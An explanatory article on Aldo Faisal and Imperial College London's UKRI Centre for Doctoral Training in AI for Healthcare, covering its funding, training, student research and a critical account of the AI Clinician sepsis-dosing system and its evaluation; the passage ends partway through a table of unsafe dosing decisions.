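# Aldo Faisal and the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in AI for Healthcare

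## Who Aldo Faisal is and how the Centre was founded and funded

Aldo Faisal is Professor of AI and Neuroscience at Imperial College London and the founding director of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in AI for Healthcare ("the Centre"), which admitted its first PhD students in October 2019. UKRI (UK Research and Innovation) is the public body that funds most state-supported research in the UK. The Centre trains computer scientists, engineers, mathematicians and doctors to build AI for medicine. In November 2023 Imperial announced a successor, the UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Digital Healthcare ("the Digital Healthcare CDT"), which Faisal also directs. The name AI4Health originally referred to the Centre alone and now covers both programmes. Faisal's research group built the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with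 sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

### Faisal's posts and research

Faisal trained in computing, physics and biology rather than medicine. According to his Imperial College London staff profile, *Professor Aldo Faisal*, he studied computer science and physics in Germany, then moved to Cambridge, where he wrote a master's thesis on how insects control a complex movement and a doctorate on why nerve cells behave so variably. He went on to study human movement with the neuroscientist Daniel Wolpert, and at various points worked for the consultancy McKinsey and as a quantitative analyst at Credit Suisse. In winter 2009 he set up the Brain & Behaviour Lab at Imperial, where he now belongs to the departments of Computing and Bioengineering. The lab studies how brains learn and control goal-directed action, and uses its findings to design technology for amputees and people with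 movement disorders. He also runs the Behaviour Analytics Lab, which analyses human behaviour from sensors and other digital data.

Since 2022 he has also held a chair in digital health at the University of Bayreuth in Germany, and the Brain & Behaviour Lab works in both countries. The University of Bayreuth's press release on his appointment to the German Ethics Council, *Bayreuth Professor Nominated for the Ethics Council* (2024), mentions one of the lab's better-known experiments, in which pianists learned to play with an extra, AI-controlled robotic thumb.

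His largest personal award is a Turing AI Fellowship, one of 15 five-year grants from UKRI. WSC Spotlight's *Aldo Faisal* dates it to 2021, and Imperial puts its value at £2 million, including money from industry. According to Dunning's *Imperial engineer to develop AI clinician to help frontline health workers*, Faisal proposed to use it to build a system that monitors patients and recommends a drug or a change of dose to a doctor, with its reasoning. Such software is called clinical decision support, and the doctor makes the decision and remains responsible for it.

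In November 2024 Imperial made him one of four co-directors of its new School of Convergence Science in Human and Artificial Intelligence. The school is meant to bring together academics from every department, according to NIHR Imperial BRC's *Imperial Schools of Convergence Science announces academic leaders* (2024). Imperial College London's *Building the future of AI* names the other three as Alessandra Russo, Payam Barnaghi and Will Branford. Faisal was still co-directing the school and directing AI4Health in April 2026, when Mundell (2026) interviewed him for *AI in healthcare*.

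### What a Centre for Doctoral Training is

In an ordinary British PhD, a student joins a supervisor's group and spends three or four years on a single project, often with little formal teaching. A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) admits students in yearly cohorts and trains them together while each does their own project. UKRI expects the cohort to last for the whole degree, with students learning from their own year and the years above and below. It also expects centres to plan projects that students can finish and write up within four funded years. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that runs many of these centres, also requires training in responsible research, as UKRI's *EPSRC Centres for Doctoral Training exercise 2023* sets out.

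The funding differs little for the individual student. Imperial's Department of Computing offers both kinds of place, and Imperial College London's *Departmental and College scholarships* lists home fees and a tax-free stipend for each. The advantage of a CDT is shared teaching and the company of other students.

Under the grant conditions in UKRI's *Centres for Doctoral Training*, an AI centre must provide at least 50 four-year studentships over its life, but the grant pays the student costs for only a proportion of them. The director has to raise the remaining money from companies, hospitals or the university. Every headline figure for Imperial's two programmes therefore combines public money with money from elsewhere, unless it covers only UKRI's share.

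### Why medical AI needs two kinds of expertise

Software that diagnoses illness or recommends treatment can legally count as a medical device, so its makers have to satisfy a regulator as well as show that it predicts accurately. The rules can determine which kind of AI a team builds. Mundell gives the example of SOAP Health, an American startup that built a personal health adviser on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Tighter rules in the UK and the EU would have prevented that approach, so Brendan Delaney, a family doctor and Imperial professor, is working with colleagues on a diagnostic system that uses neuro-symbolic AI instead. This combines patterns learned from data with explicit logic, which makes its conclusions easier to explain and less likely to be made up. An engineer who learned about the regulations only after training a model might have to start again, while a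 regulatory specialist who didn't know machine learning would struggle to judge which alternative could work. Imperial's programme aims for what it calls "patient-ready" AI, which meets the ethical, legal and regulatory requirements for use in care.

### The 2018 funding round

The Centre came out of a national push for AI skills. In 2018 UKRI committed £100 million to 16 doctoral centres in AI at 14 universities. Times Higher Education linked the investment to Wendy Hall's review of the AI industry, in which the computer scientist stressed spending on skills. According to *How we work in artificial intelligence*, a further £78 million comes from partner organisations and £23 million from the universities, and UKRI expects about 1,000 students over eight years.

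Four of the 16 centres specialised in health or biomedicine. Imperial's was AI for Healthcare. University College London (UCL) won a centre in AI-enabled healthcare systems, Leeds one in medical diagnosis and care, and Edinburgh one in biomedical AI.

Imperial's plan differed from the others most clearly in size. Idle's *Doctoral Training in Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* gives a target of 100 PhD students and clinical PhD fellows (doctors or other health professionals taking a PhD) in five yearly cohorts, twice UKRI's minimum. AI-Medical, the Leeds centre, aims for "over 50". The UKRI grants do not explain the difference, since Brogan's *Imperial to train more leaders in artificial intelligence thanks to UKRI funding* puts Imperial's at £7.1 million, and the average across the 16 centres was £6.25 million. Industry and Imperial were to add £12.9 million, about £1.80 for every pound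 from UKRI, bringing the total to £20 million. Across the whole round, partners and universities roughly matched the public money. Brogan does not say how the £12.9 million was divided between industry and Imperial, or how much of it was cash.

When Imperial announced the award, it cited the AI Clinician, a working research system that Faisal's team had recently developed with researchers from MIT and Philips Healthcare. Imperial also had three NHS trusts as partners from the start.

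Idle sets out two "grand technical challenges" for the Centre. The first is generalisable AI. Many AI systems do well on narrow problems such as video games but fail in more varied settings, where they meet cases unlike those they learned from. Medicine is a hard test because patients differ enormously and mistakes can be fatal. Idle therefore lists research topics that include AI whose reasoning people can inspect, learning from small amounts of data, learning without exposing private records, and the safety of autonomous systems. The Centre's founders expected methods that worked in medicine to be useful well beyond it.

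The second challenge is affordable healthcare, with the argument that faster and more accurate decisions would reduce both suffering and cost. Brogan's examples are making nurses more productive, detecting disease earlier and monitoring health more precisely. Neither Brogan nor Idle gives a measurable target for either challenge, such as a saving per patient or a number of systems in use. The student numbers are the only founding aim an outsider could easily check.

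### The 2023 renewal

UKRI ran a second competition in 2023, worth £117 million. After panel meetings in April, it invited 32 teams to submit full proposals, and it announced 12 winners on the eve of that November's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. UKRI valued the partners' contribution at a further £110 million, in cash or in kind, such as facilities or expertise.

Faisal led Imperial's bid with nine colleagues, among them the surgeon Ara Darzi and the statistician Deborah Ashby. In their outline, which UKRI (2023) published with 31 others, they based their case on staffing. They said that the NHS alone would need 10,000 data and AI people over the next five years, and that it therefore needed specialists in patient-ready AI who could work under heavy regulation. The team proposed to train 100 PhD students and at least five clinical PhD fellows in five cohorts, with three NHS trusts and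 clinical institutions as partners and more than 20 studentships from industry.

This case is numerically weak. The outline gives no source for the 10,000, and 105 researchers would be only about one per cent of that number. The first cohort started in the 2024–25 academic year, so on a four-year degree its members would not finish until about 2028, around the end of the five-year period. The proposal makes more sense as a plan to train the small number of people who design and test medical AI than as an answer to a general staff shortage.

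All four of the 2018 health centres had successor bids among the 32 outlines, but UKRI funded only Imperial's and Edinburgh's among its 12 awards. Imperial's plan was again the larger. AI4BI CDT, the new Edinburgh centre, has funding for five cohorts of twelve, or 60 students. Imperial's programme had grown beyond its outline by 2023, when NHS R&D Forum's *New £28m Centre to forge the next generation of AI digital healthcare* reported £28 million for over 120 researchers. The article does not give UKRI's share. The 12 awards averaged just under £10 million, so unless Imperial's was about 50% above that average, most of the money comes from partners and the university.

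### Reconciling the published totals

Two larger figures have appeared since. In September 2025 Faisal told the AI4Health Industry Day that the two programmes aimed to train 233 PhD students by 2032, according to a post on the programme's blog (on the page headed by Imperial College London's *PhD Researchers Inspire at Public Engagement Showcase*). World Health Summit's *Aldo Faisal*, a speaker biography, puts their combined value at £55 million. The figures look inconsistent mainly because they cover different things.

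| Figure | Programme | Date and source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| £7.1 million | The Centre | Founding announcement, Brogan | UKRI's grant only |
| £20 million | The Centre | Founding announcement, Brogan | Planned total from UKRI, industry and Imperial |
| £28 million | Digital Healthcare CDT | November 2023, NHS R&D Forum | Announced total, not split by source |
| £55 million | Both | 2024 or later, World Health Summit | Combined total, not split by source |
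| 100 PhDs | The Centre | 2019, Idle | Target, including clinical PhD fellows |
| 100 PhDs and at least 5 clinical fellows | Digital Healthcare CDT | April 2023, UKRI | Proposal, before the award |
| Over 120 researchers | Digital Healthcare CDT | November 2023, NHS R&D Forum | Target, including clinical PhD fellows |
| 233 PhDs by 2032 | Both | September 2025, Imperial College London | Combined target |

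The student numbers are consistent. Adding 100 to "over 120" gives more than 220, and 233 is possible if either programme recruits slightly more students than announced. The date is also consistent, since a second set of five cohorts starting in 2024 would admit its last students in 2028, who would finish in 2032. All of these figures are training targets, not counts of completed doctorates.

The two announced budgets, £20 million and £28 million, total £48 million, which is £7 million less than the £55 million in the biography. Later contributions from partners could account for the difference, but the biography includes no breakdown. The safer figure is £48 million in planned funding, of which Imperial identifies only £7.1 million as UKRI's in its announcements. Faisal's £2 million fellowship is a separate award for his own research.

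### Admissions in 2026

Imperial College London was still recruiting for its AI for Healthcare Programme in 2026. It advertised a PhD place for that October on forecasting eczema severity, with a bursary of £23,805 a year and a closing date of 3 August. The Department of Computing's scholarships page, which includes other awards for the same year, lists AI for Healthcare studentships as typically starting every October.

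The second grant probably funds these places. The Centre planned five yearly intakes from 2019, the last of which would have been in 2023, and FindAPhD's *PhD opportunities at the UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training* advertised the 2024 places under the Digital Healthcare name. Imperial College London has not kept the two names separate since, and its notice for 2025–26 entry invited applications to the "AI for Healthcare CDT programme". Students from the Centre's later cohorts were still within their four years in May 2025. Imperial's *AI4Health Centre showcases latest research at National UKRI Conference* (2025) reported that some of them presented their work in York that month alongside researchers from the Leeds, UCL and Edinburgh centres.

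## How the Centre trains researchers with hospitals and companies

### From application to thesis

Applicants to the AI for Healthcare programme need very high marks but no medical background. For entry in 2025–26, Imperial College London asked for a first-class four-year degree and a master's with distinction, or the equivalent. The subject could be computing, engineering, mathematics, physics, statistics, biology or medicine, as long as the applicant could code and knew mathematics and statistics. Students received funding for home-rate fees, a bursary of £22,780 and money for conferences. The bursary for 2026 was about £1,000 higher, and Imperial offered up to £31,000 to home students who joined the TechExpert pilot scheme.

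Each student has two supervisors, a clinician and an AI researcher, according to Imperial College London's *New Centre for Doctoral Training in AI for Healthcare launched*. Some have a third from a company. On the eczema project that Imperial advertised in 2026, Reiko Tanaka of the bioengineering department supervises the AI work, Adnan Custovic of the National Heart and Lung Institute supervises the medical work, and Gwendal Josse represents the drug company Pierre Fabre Laboratories. The student will combine smartphone photographs, patients' own severity scores and skin measurements to forecast how one person's eczema will change. The student's model must include known disease mechanisms, so that a doctor can trace a forecast to a biological cause.

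Not every project has this pairing. Imperial College London's *AI for pathogen deep-sequence analytics*, an advert for a place that Imperial aimed to fill by December 2025, splits supervision equally between Yingzhen Li in computing and Oliver Ratmann in mathematics. The project concerns genetic data from pathogens, which is not closely tied to bedside care. But Imperial promises in its listing for doctors that every doctoral researcher will have at least one clinical supervisor, and this project will not have one unless one joins later.

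Idle divides the PhD, which lasts up to four years, into three phases. Students learn skills in the foundation phase and carry out their project in the research phase. The third, the impact phase, is the vaguest, and its stated purpose is to "drive PhD impact". Students also take courses and workshops, and organise some of the training themselves.

FindAPhD's listing for the Digital Healthcare CDT has the most detailed description of the teaching. Students study technical AI, healthcare ethics, regulation, clinical practice and how to engage patients. They also get practical experience with NHS databases and with biobanking, the storage of blood, tissue and other samples for research. Seminars and hackathons bring together students from different disciplines. The listing doesn't include teaching hours or assessments, so it's unclear whether students learn to prepare a regulatory application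 themselves.

In one public engagement training exercise, three teams of students had to present the programme to an imaginary party of visitors that included the health secretary, a Silicon Valley executive and NHS patients. The winning team drew the programme's research as a London Underground map. The exercise is useful practice in explaining research to patients, but patient involvement usually goes further, with patients helping to choose the research question or design the study, for example.

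### What the partners give and get

The three founding NHS partners are Imperial College Healthcare, Royal Brompton and Harefield, and Royal Marsden, which together treat more than two million patients a year. They give students places to do research on site and access to clinicians who know where current practice fails. In return they get researchers working on hospital problems, and their own doctors can apply to do a PhD. The programme's hospital partners abroad include the Children's Hospital of Orange County in California, which has signed an agreement with Imperial College London. The two have pooled 36,000 of the hospital's anonymised records with 20,000 from the NHS for research on a children's version of the AI Clinician.

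Companies help write course material, teach regulation and entrepreneurship, and provide data. The Centre's sister centre at the University of Edinburgh, which was looking for companies to sponsor PhD projects starting in 2027, offers them "access to leading expertise as well as emerging talent" and a part in developing the projects, according to its page *Partner with our CDT*. Imperial's partners presumably have similar motives.

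A full list of Imperial's partners is harder to establish. Idle wrote of "dozens" of companies in 2019. According to a description on FounderNest, a business directory, the programme has over 40 industry partners and start-ups, as well as "both UK medical regulators", but none of them are named. Individual projects are better evidence because they show what a company does, as with Pierre Fabre and the eczema forecasts.

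According to Brogan's figures, industry and Imperial were to pay most of the first programme's costs, but the eczema advert does not specify who funds that place. In both adverts, supervisors outline the project before they recruit a student. Idle calls the wider process "co-creation" between students, supervisors and partners, but applicants to these projects have to accept the broad aim.

### Meeting regulators and officials

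Students also meet the people who will judge or buy their work. At the Industry Day on 24 September 2025, Alex Zaretsky of the British Standards Institution, the national standards body, spoke about certifying AI as a medical device. Paul Comerford of the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, covered data minimisation. This rule, that an organisation should use no more personal data than it needs, affects AI researchers directly because they usually want as much data as they can get.

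Sultan Haider of Siemens Healthineers, which makes scanners, told the audience that innovators should start by getting a mandate for change. Dimitris Spathis of Google discussed how foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, might use signals from personal devices. Another example came from Oracle and health services in Lewisham, south London, which used a model to predict who would miss a hospital appointment and contacted over 20,000 patients between March and August 2024. In its account of the day, Imperial reports fewer missed appointments and lower costs but does not give the size of either change.

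At the programme's London Data Week event on 10 July 2025, speakers discussed how to regulate medical AI, how to get hospitals to adopt it and whether it could make the NHS more efficient. Colin Wilson, a senior civil servant in the Office for Life Sciences, argued that clinicians will not adopt AI without a deliberate effort to build trust. Ahmed Fetit, who teaches on the programme, had invited him. Fetit was Wilson's mentor on an Imperial fellowship that pairs civil servants with AI researchers. In Imperial College London's *Bridging Sectors, Building Trust*, Wilson credits the fellowship with "a new direction for the work I was doing on trust". This is one participant's testimonial on the organiser's own site, but it shows that the contact influenced a policymaker as well as informing students.

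### Predicting when to collect eggs in IVF

Simon Hanassab's PhD research is about timing in IVF. The patient first takes hormones that grow several follicles, the small sacs in her ovaries that may each contain an egg. An injection called the trigger then makes the eggs mature, and doctors collect them about a day and a half later. Follicles that are too small or too large at the time of the trigger are less likely to yield a usable egg. Clinics generally give the injection once the two or three largest follicles have reached 17 or 18 mm, regardless of the size of the others.

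Hanassab, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence to identify follicles that optimize clinical outcomes*, looked back at the first IVF cycle of 19,082 patients at nine British and two Polish clinics. They counted each patient's follicles at every size from 6 to 26 mm on the day of the trigger, and trained a model to predict the number of eggs from those counts. They tested the model on each of the eleven clinics in turn, leaving that clinic's data out of the training. To find which sizes mattered, they shuffled the counts for one size at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. For mature eggs, which clinics had recorded for 14,140 of the patients, follicles of 13–18 mm mattered most.

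The model's predictions are not accurate enough to be very useful to an individual patient. They were wrong by 3.6 mature eggs on average, when the average patient produced 9.6. A simpler model that used only the total number of follicles was wrong by 3.9 on average, so including the follicles' sizes reduced the average error by about 0.3 eggs.

The link to births was also small. For every extra ten percentage points of follicles in the 13–18 mm range, the odds of a live birth were 3% higher, with a confidence interval from no effect to 6%. About 30% of these patients had a baby, so a 3% rise in the odds would raise that rate by roughly 0.6 percentage points. The study can't show that a different trigger time would cause more births, because doctors chose the timing and their reasons may have been connected to a patient's chances.

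Hanassab and colleagues therefore call for a randomised trial. According to Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust's *AI analysis could help guide the optimum time to collect eggs*, the team plans to build a tool to support doctors' decisions throughout IVF and will apply for funding to test it in trials. The published rule is still several steps from a product that a clinic could use.

### Tracking the spine during surgery

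Connor Daly's project is further from use with patients. Navigation systems can show spinal surgeons where the bones lie, but current systems rely on markers anchored to the bone, which take time to fit and can cause complications. Daly wants to replace the markers with a camera that records colour and depth.

Daly, Marconi and colleagues (2025) began the work for *Towards Markerless Intraoperative Tracking of Deformable Spine Tissue* by collecting data from real operations, because earlier studies had used cadavers. They filmed 27 operations and used the 24 on the lower back, training their models on 20 and testing them on four. They trained one model to pick out the exposed spine in the camera's view and find the matching area on a scan taken before surgery. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the team's labels, it scored 0.78 for the camera view but only 0.37 for the scan. The labels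 were approximate because the team had aligned the scan and video using surface points that the surgeon indicated.

The paper supports the claim that its dataset is the first of its kind from real surgery. The team analysed recordings, and no surgeon used the system to navigate. The programme's blog makes a broader claim, describing the work as the "first real-world clinical application of markerless tracking".

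A year later, *Bridging the Markerless Tracking Validation Gap* (Daly, Russo and colleagues, 2026) described a better way to check the tracking. Surgeons already take X-rays during these operations to confirm which vertebra they are working on. The team placed a board of markers where both the X-ray machine and the camera could see it, which let them calculate each vertebra's true position in the camera's view. In a laboratory test on four sheep vertebrae, the calculation was accurate to about 2.1 mm and 3.4 degrees. They then used it to compare two tracking methods on three surgical recordings totalling 11 vertebrae and 1,500 frames.

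| Method | Average position error | Average rotation error | Fully automatic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align the whole spine as one piece | 4.8 mm | 4.5° | No |
| Align each vertebra separately | 4.5 mm | 8.4° | Yes |
| Limit commonly cited for surgical navigation | 2 mm | 5° | – |

Aligning the whole spine brings the average rotation error within its limit, but the position error is still more than twice its limit, and someone has to adjust the alignment by hand. The X-ray check will also need to improve, because its own error of about 2 mm is too large to confirm reliably that a future method meets a 2 mm limit. Daly and colleagues are collecting more cases.

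### From cardiology to AI trials

Kavitha Vimalesvaran, a clinical PhD fellow, was training as a cardiologist in north-west London when she joined the Centre's first cohort. In Healthcare Digital's *AI software to improve hospital patient turnaround times*, she describes herself as "programming naïve" at the start. She researched MRI scans of the heart. Staff can't take every type of image of every patient, so she worked on software that detects a problem from a few images and indicates which patients need more. *Detecting Aortic Valve Pathology from the 3-Chamber Cine Cardiac MRI View* (2022) describes one such system, which looks for narrowed or leaking heart valves. On data from 1,017 patients at three NHS hospitals, its average accuracy was 93%.

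In June 2022, while still a PhD student, she became a clinical AI fellow at Guy's and St Thomas', another London NHS trust, according to GSTT CSC's *Kavitha Vimalesvaran*. There she led the setup of a trial of qER, Qure.ai's commercial software for finding urgent abnormalities on head CT scans. Her team recruited four hospital sites, wrote the protocol and calculated how many patients they needed. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence* describes a plan for a 13-month trial in which the sites adopt the software in stages, so that researchers can separate its effect from other changes over time. The trial mainly tests whether patients in emergency departments get their scan reports sooner.

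She also co-authored *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (2026), in which Novak and colleagues compared how well clinicians read head scans with and without AI. With AI, the clinicians caught more critical abnormalities but also raised more false alarms. Emergency clinicians using AI caught about as many critical abnormalities as radiologists did without it.

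Vimalesvaran is the kind of doctor the Centre's founders hoped to train, one who can both build AI and test AI made by others. The Centre deserves only part of the credit, because the NHS fellowship let her lead a trial and Qure.ai made the software.

### Evidence on outcomes

A few careers and papers can't show how the programme performs overall. That would require data on where its graduates work, which companies they have founded and which of their tools hospitals use. The winning Underground map had a line for graduate outcomes, but the blog post about it includes no employment figures. Three young companies presented at Industry Day. Enacuity and SurgeryAI work on surgery, and Cardiovolt.ai predicts disease from heart traces, but Imperial does not describe any of them as the programme's spin-outs.

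The main figure on outputs comes from a student team at the engagement showcase, which calculated that citations of the programme's research had risen by more than 80% in two years. The team attributed the rise to collaboration across disciplines and "world-class training", but citations would have risen without either because a new centre has more papers to cite each year. If it publishes the same number of papers every year and each paper receives ten citations a year, its annual citations will be two-thirds higher in the fifth year than in the third. The increase should be larger for a growing programme in a fast-growing field.

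The team also compared cohorts by h-index, the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. This comparison has a similar problem, because earlier cohorts have had longer to publish and be cited.

Citations also do not measure benefit to patients. Other researchers may cite a paper because they use its dataset, disagree with it or need an example of a method. They could cite Hanassab's study hundreds of times before anyone finds out whether its rule leads to more births.

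UKRI describes the 2018 centres by their funding, their 300-plus partner organisations and the number of students they will train, all of which are inputs. To measure what the centres add, an independent evaluator would have to compare their graduates with similar students who took an ordinary PhD. Imperial admits people with first-class degrees and distinctions, many of whom would probably have done well anywhere.

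### Whether industry steers the research

Companies help decide which research questions get money, data and supervisors, so they can influence a programme without interfering in any result. In the eczema project, the company's and patients' interests are largely the same, since patients currently have no tool that forecasts their symptoms. Those interests could differ over the Centre's founding aim of affordable healthcare, because a drug company has little commercial reason to sponsor a study of whether patients could manage with less of its product.

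Control of data may matter as much as money. Hanassab's records came from TFP Fertility, a company that runs IVF clinics, under a non-disclosure agreement. The researchers can't share them, so anyone who wants to repeat the analysis has to apply to the company, some of whose staff co-wrote the paper. But an academic team would have struggled to assemble 19,082 cases without such a partner. The agreement was on non-commercial terms, the NHS's research authority approved the study, and the team published its code.

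Joint supervision, the programme's main structural safeguard, gives academics and usually a clinician a say in every project. UKRI's requirement to teach responsible research should also help students recognise conflicts of interest. These measures protect projects already under way but have little effect on which projects companies choose to support. To judge those choices, outsiders would need to know who sponsors each studentship, how much they pay and whether they can delay publication.

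## How the AI Clinician was built, criticised and tested for safety

The AI Clinician is the Faisal group's longest-running attempt to use an algorithm at the bedside, and Imperial cited it when announcing the Centre. The Centre did not produce the original system, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), a year before the first cohort arrived. Matthieu Komorowski, a doctor, did his PhD with Faisal and the intensive care specialist Anthony Gordon, funded by EPSRC and an Imperial scholarship.

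The Centre became involved later and is listed as an author affiliation on four papers, published from 2022 to 2025, about the system's safety and how doctors respond to AI advice. Their two lead authors are Paul Festor, who was an Imperial PhD candidate in 2022, and Myura Nagendran. The affiliations do not show who funded the work, but the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) names York's Assuring Autonomy programme as the funder of the safety project.

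### Learning doses from hospital records

Sepsis can lower a patient's blood pressure so far that organs fail. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. Komorowski's team approached this problem with reinforcement learning, a method that uses records or trials of actions and their results to learn which actions lead to the best long-run outcome.

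The researchers started with the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions of adults with sepsis at a Boston teaching hospital, taken from a public database called MIMIC-III. They divided up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted similar steps into 750 groups. Each group became a "state" that a patient could be in, and two more states represented death and discharge.

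The team then simplified the treatments to 25 combinations, with five choices for each of the two drugs (no drug or one of four dose ranges). For every state and combination, they counted how often patients moved to each of the other states over the next four hours. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the system could recommend only treatments that doctors had used reasonably often.

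The algorithm gained 100 points if a patient survived to 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died. It started with a policy that assigned a random dose combination to each state. It then estimated the expected points from each state, switched to the best combination in each, and repeated these steps until the policy stopped changing.

The team built 500 versions, each from a random 80% of the Boston admissions. They scored each version on the other 20% and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of its score. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive care units, from a database owned by Philips. That database did not record 90-day survival, so they used deaths in hospital.

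### The results and the 98% claim

On the Philips data, the doctors' policy scored 56.9 and the AI Clinician's scored 84.5, on a scale from −100 to 100. The system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Its policy would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with the actual 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones.

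Wighton went further in Imperial's press release, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, writing that the system "matched or was better than the human doctors' decision" 98% of the time. Neither the main text of the paper nor its methods section contains this figure. Doctors gave close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and close to the recommended fluid dose 36% of the time, so most of the 98% would have to be decisions on which the system disagreed with the doctor and was right. The records can't show that, because nobody knows what would have happened to those patients if they had received the recommended dose.

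The AI Clinician learned from 13,666 admissions, roughly one career's worth by Faisal's own estimate that an intensive care doctor sees about 15,000 patients before retiring. Faisal also told Wighton that the system had seen nearly 100,000 patients and had the lifetime experience of eight doctors, but that total includes the admissions the team used to choose and test it.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

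The scores of 56.9 and 84.5 come from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a new treatment policy would do from records of patients treated under a different one. The team used a form of importance sampling. This method gives most weight to the patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. For one patient's record, the weight is

$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctor}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

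Here *s* is the patient's state at step *t*, *a* is the dose combination the doctor gave, and each π is the probability that a policy chooses that combination in that state.

A deterministic policy always recommends the same combination in a given state, so a single disagreement makes the product zero. Suppose doctors choose the recommended combination with probability 0.2 at each of ten steps. The chance that they follow the policy throughout is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Any record in which they did would have a weight of nearly ten million, and that one patient's survival or death would decide the result. The 0.2 is realistic for the AI Clinician, because doctors agreed with it on 58% of vasopressor doses and 36% of fluid doses, so they would agree on both about 21% of the time if the two were independent.

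The team divided by the total of the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but can bias it. They also softened the policy, so that it chose the recommended combination 99% of the time and any of the other 24 in the remaining 1%. This keeps every patient in the calculation, but one disagreement between doctor and policy still reduces a patient's weight about 2,400-fold, if the 1% is spread evenly and doctors were as likely to pick the recommended dose as the one they gave.

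Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how little data can remain after weighting. They trained a similar sepsis policy on the Boston database, also with 750 states, and tested it on 3,855 patients. Only 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 were also atypical, staying in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients in general. Faisal and Komorowski co-authored this warning, which appeared five months before the AI Clinician paper.

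Gottesman and colleagues also give a rough way to convert a policy's score into a death rate. For the AI Clinician's results, using the paper's small discount for later outcomes and about 14 steps per patient, the doctors' score of 56.9 converts to a death rate of about 17%. This is close to the 16.4% the hospitals recorded, so the conversion works well. The system's score of 84.5 converts to less than 2%. Komorowski's team noted that attempts to find new treatments for sepsis had failed for 10 to 15 years, and better doses of two existing drugs are very unlikely to prevent around nine in ten deaths. The score probably overstates the benefit by a wide margin.

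### Confounding

The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations has a different weakness. Sicker patients receive more drugs and are also more likely to die. The drugs will therefore appear more harmful than they are unless the 48 variables include everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, and no statistical test can confirm that they do.

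Gottesman and colleagues tested this kind of evidence by plotting mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses. Their trained policy produced the expected U shape, with mortality lowest where the gap was zero, but so did a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. The AI Clinician paper uses the same kind of plot and divides doses into ranges in the same way, so its U-shaped curves are weak evidence that following the system would save lives.

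The choice of states also affects which treatments are recommended. When Gottesman's team grouped patients into 100 states and reran the clustering from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first policy on only 26% of treatments. Komorowski's team dealt with this variation by building 500 versions and choosing one, but that doesn't explain why equally reasonable versions should recommend different treatments for the same patient.

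### The dispute with Jeter

The sharpest outside criticism came from Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They found that in most of the 500 versions, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than real doctors. They blamed the scoring, because when a very sick patient died despite good treatment, the death counted against the doctors but hardly against the AI Clinician if it had recommended a different treatment.

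Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug score comes only from patients who received no drugs, and that these are the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not benefit in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. The first point is correct, but it implies that the method can make a dangerous policy look good. The second is weaker, because a policy can recommend vasopressors widely and still get most of its score from healthier patients for whom it and the doctors agreed on no treatment. The distribution of the weights would show whether this happened, but the reply does not include it.

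Jeter's team also objected to the four-hour steps. Vasopressors work almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure could collapse and recover with treatment within a single step. The data would then pair a normal average pressure with a dose of vasopressor, and the system might learn to give the drug to patients who do not need it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise with the available data.

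They had a better answer on the choice of reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the system for restoring blood pressure as well as for survival. But randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between higher and lower blood pressure targets, and some treatments that improve short-term measurements make long-term survival worse. Rewarding survival alone avoids building a doubtful assumption into the system.

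Jeter's attempt to reproduce the work was less conclusive. His team used data from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and divided it into one-hour steps. Their version recommended no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours. Komorowski's team pointed out that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one case proves little. Both points are fair, although Jeter had asked for the original code in October 2018 and did not receive a link until February 2019.

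The reply also contains new evidence on how unusual the recommendations are. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended combination more than 5% of the time. The authors present this as reassurance, but in the remaining states, almost a third of the total, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less.

The two sides mostly agreed about the system's readiness. Komorowski and colleagues described it as "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device and called for trials with real patients.

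### Penalising dangerous doses

The York project started from the safety researcher Yan Jia's observation that nothing in the AI Clinician prevented it from recommending an obviously dangerous dose. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues worked with intensive care doctors to define four dangerous dosing decisions, then counted how often doctors had made them at 984,269 decision points in the Boston data.

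| Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Very low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
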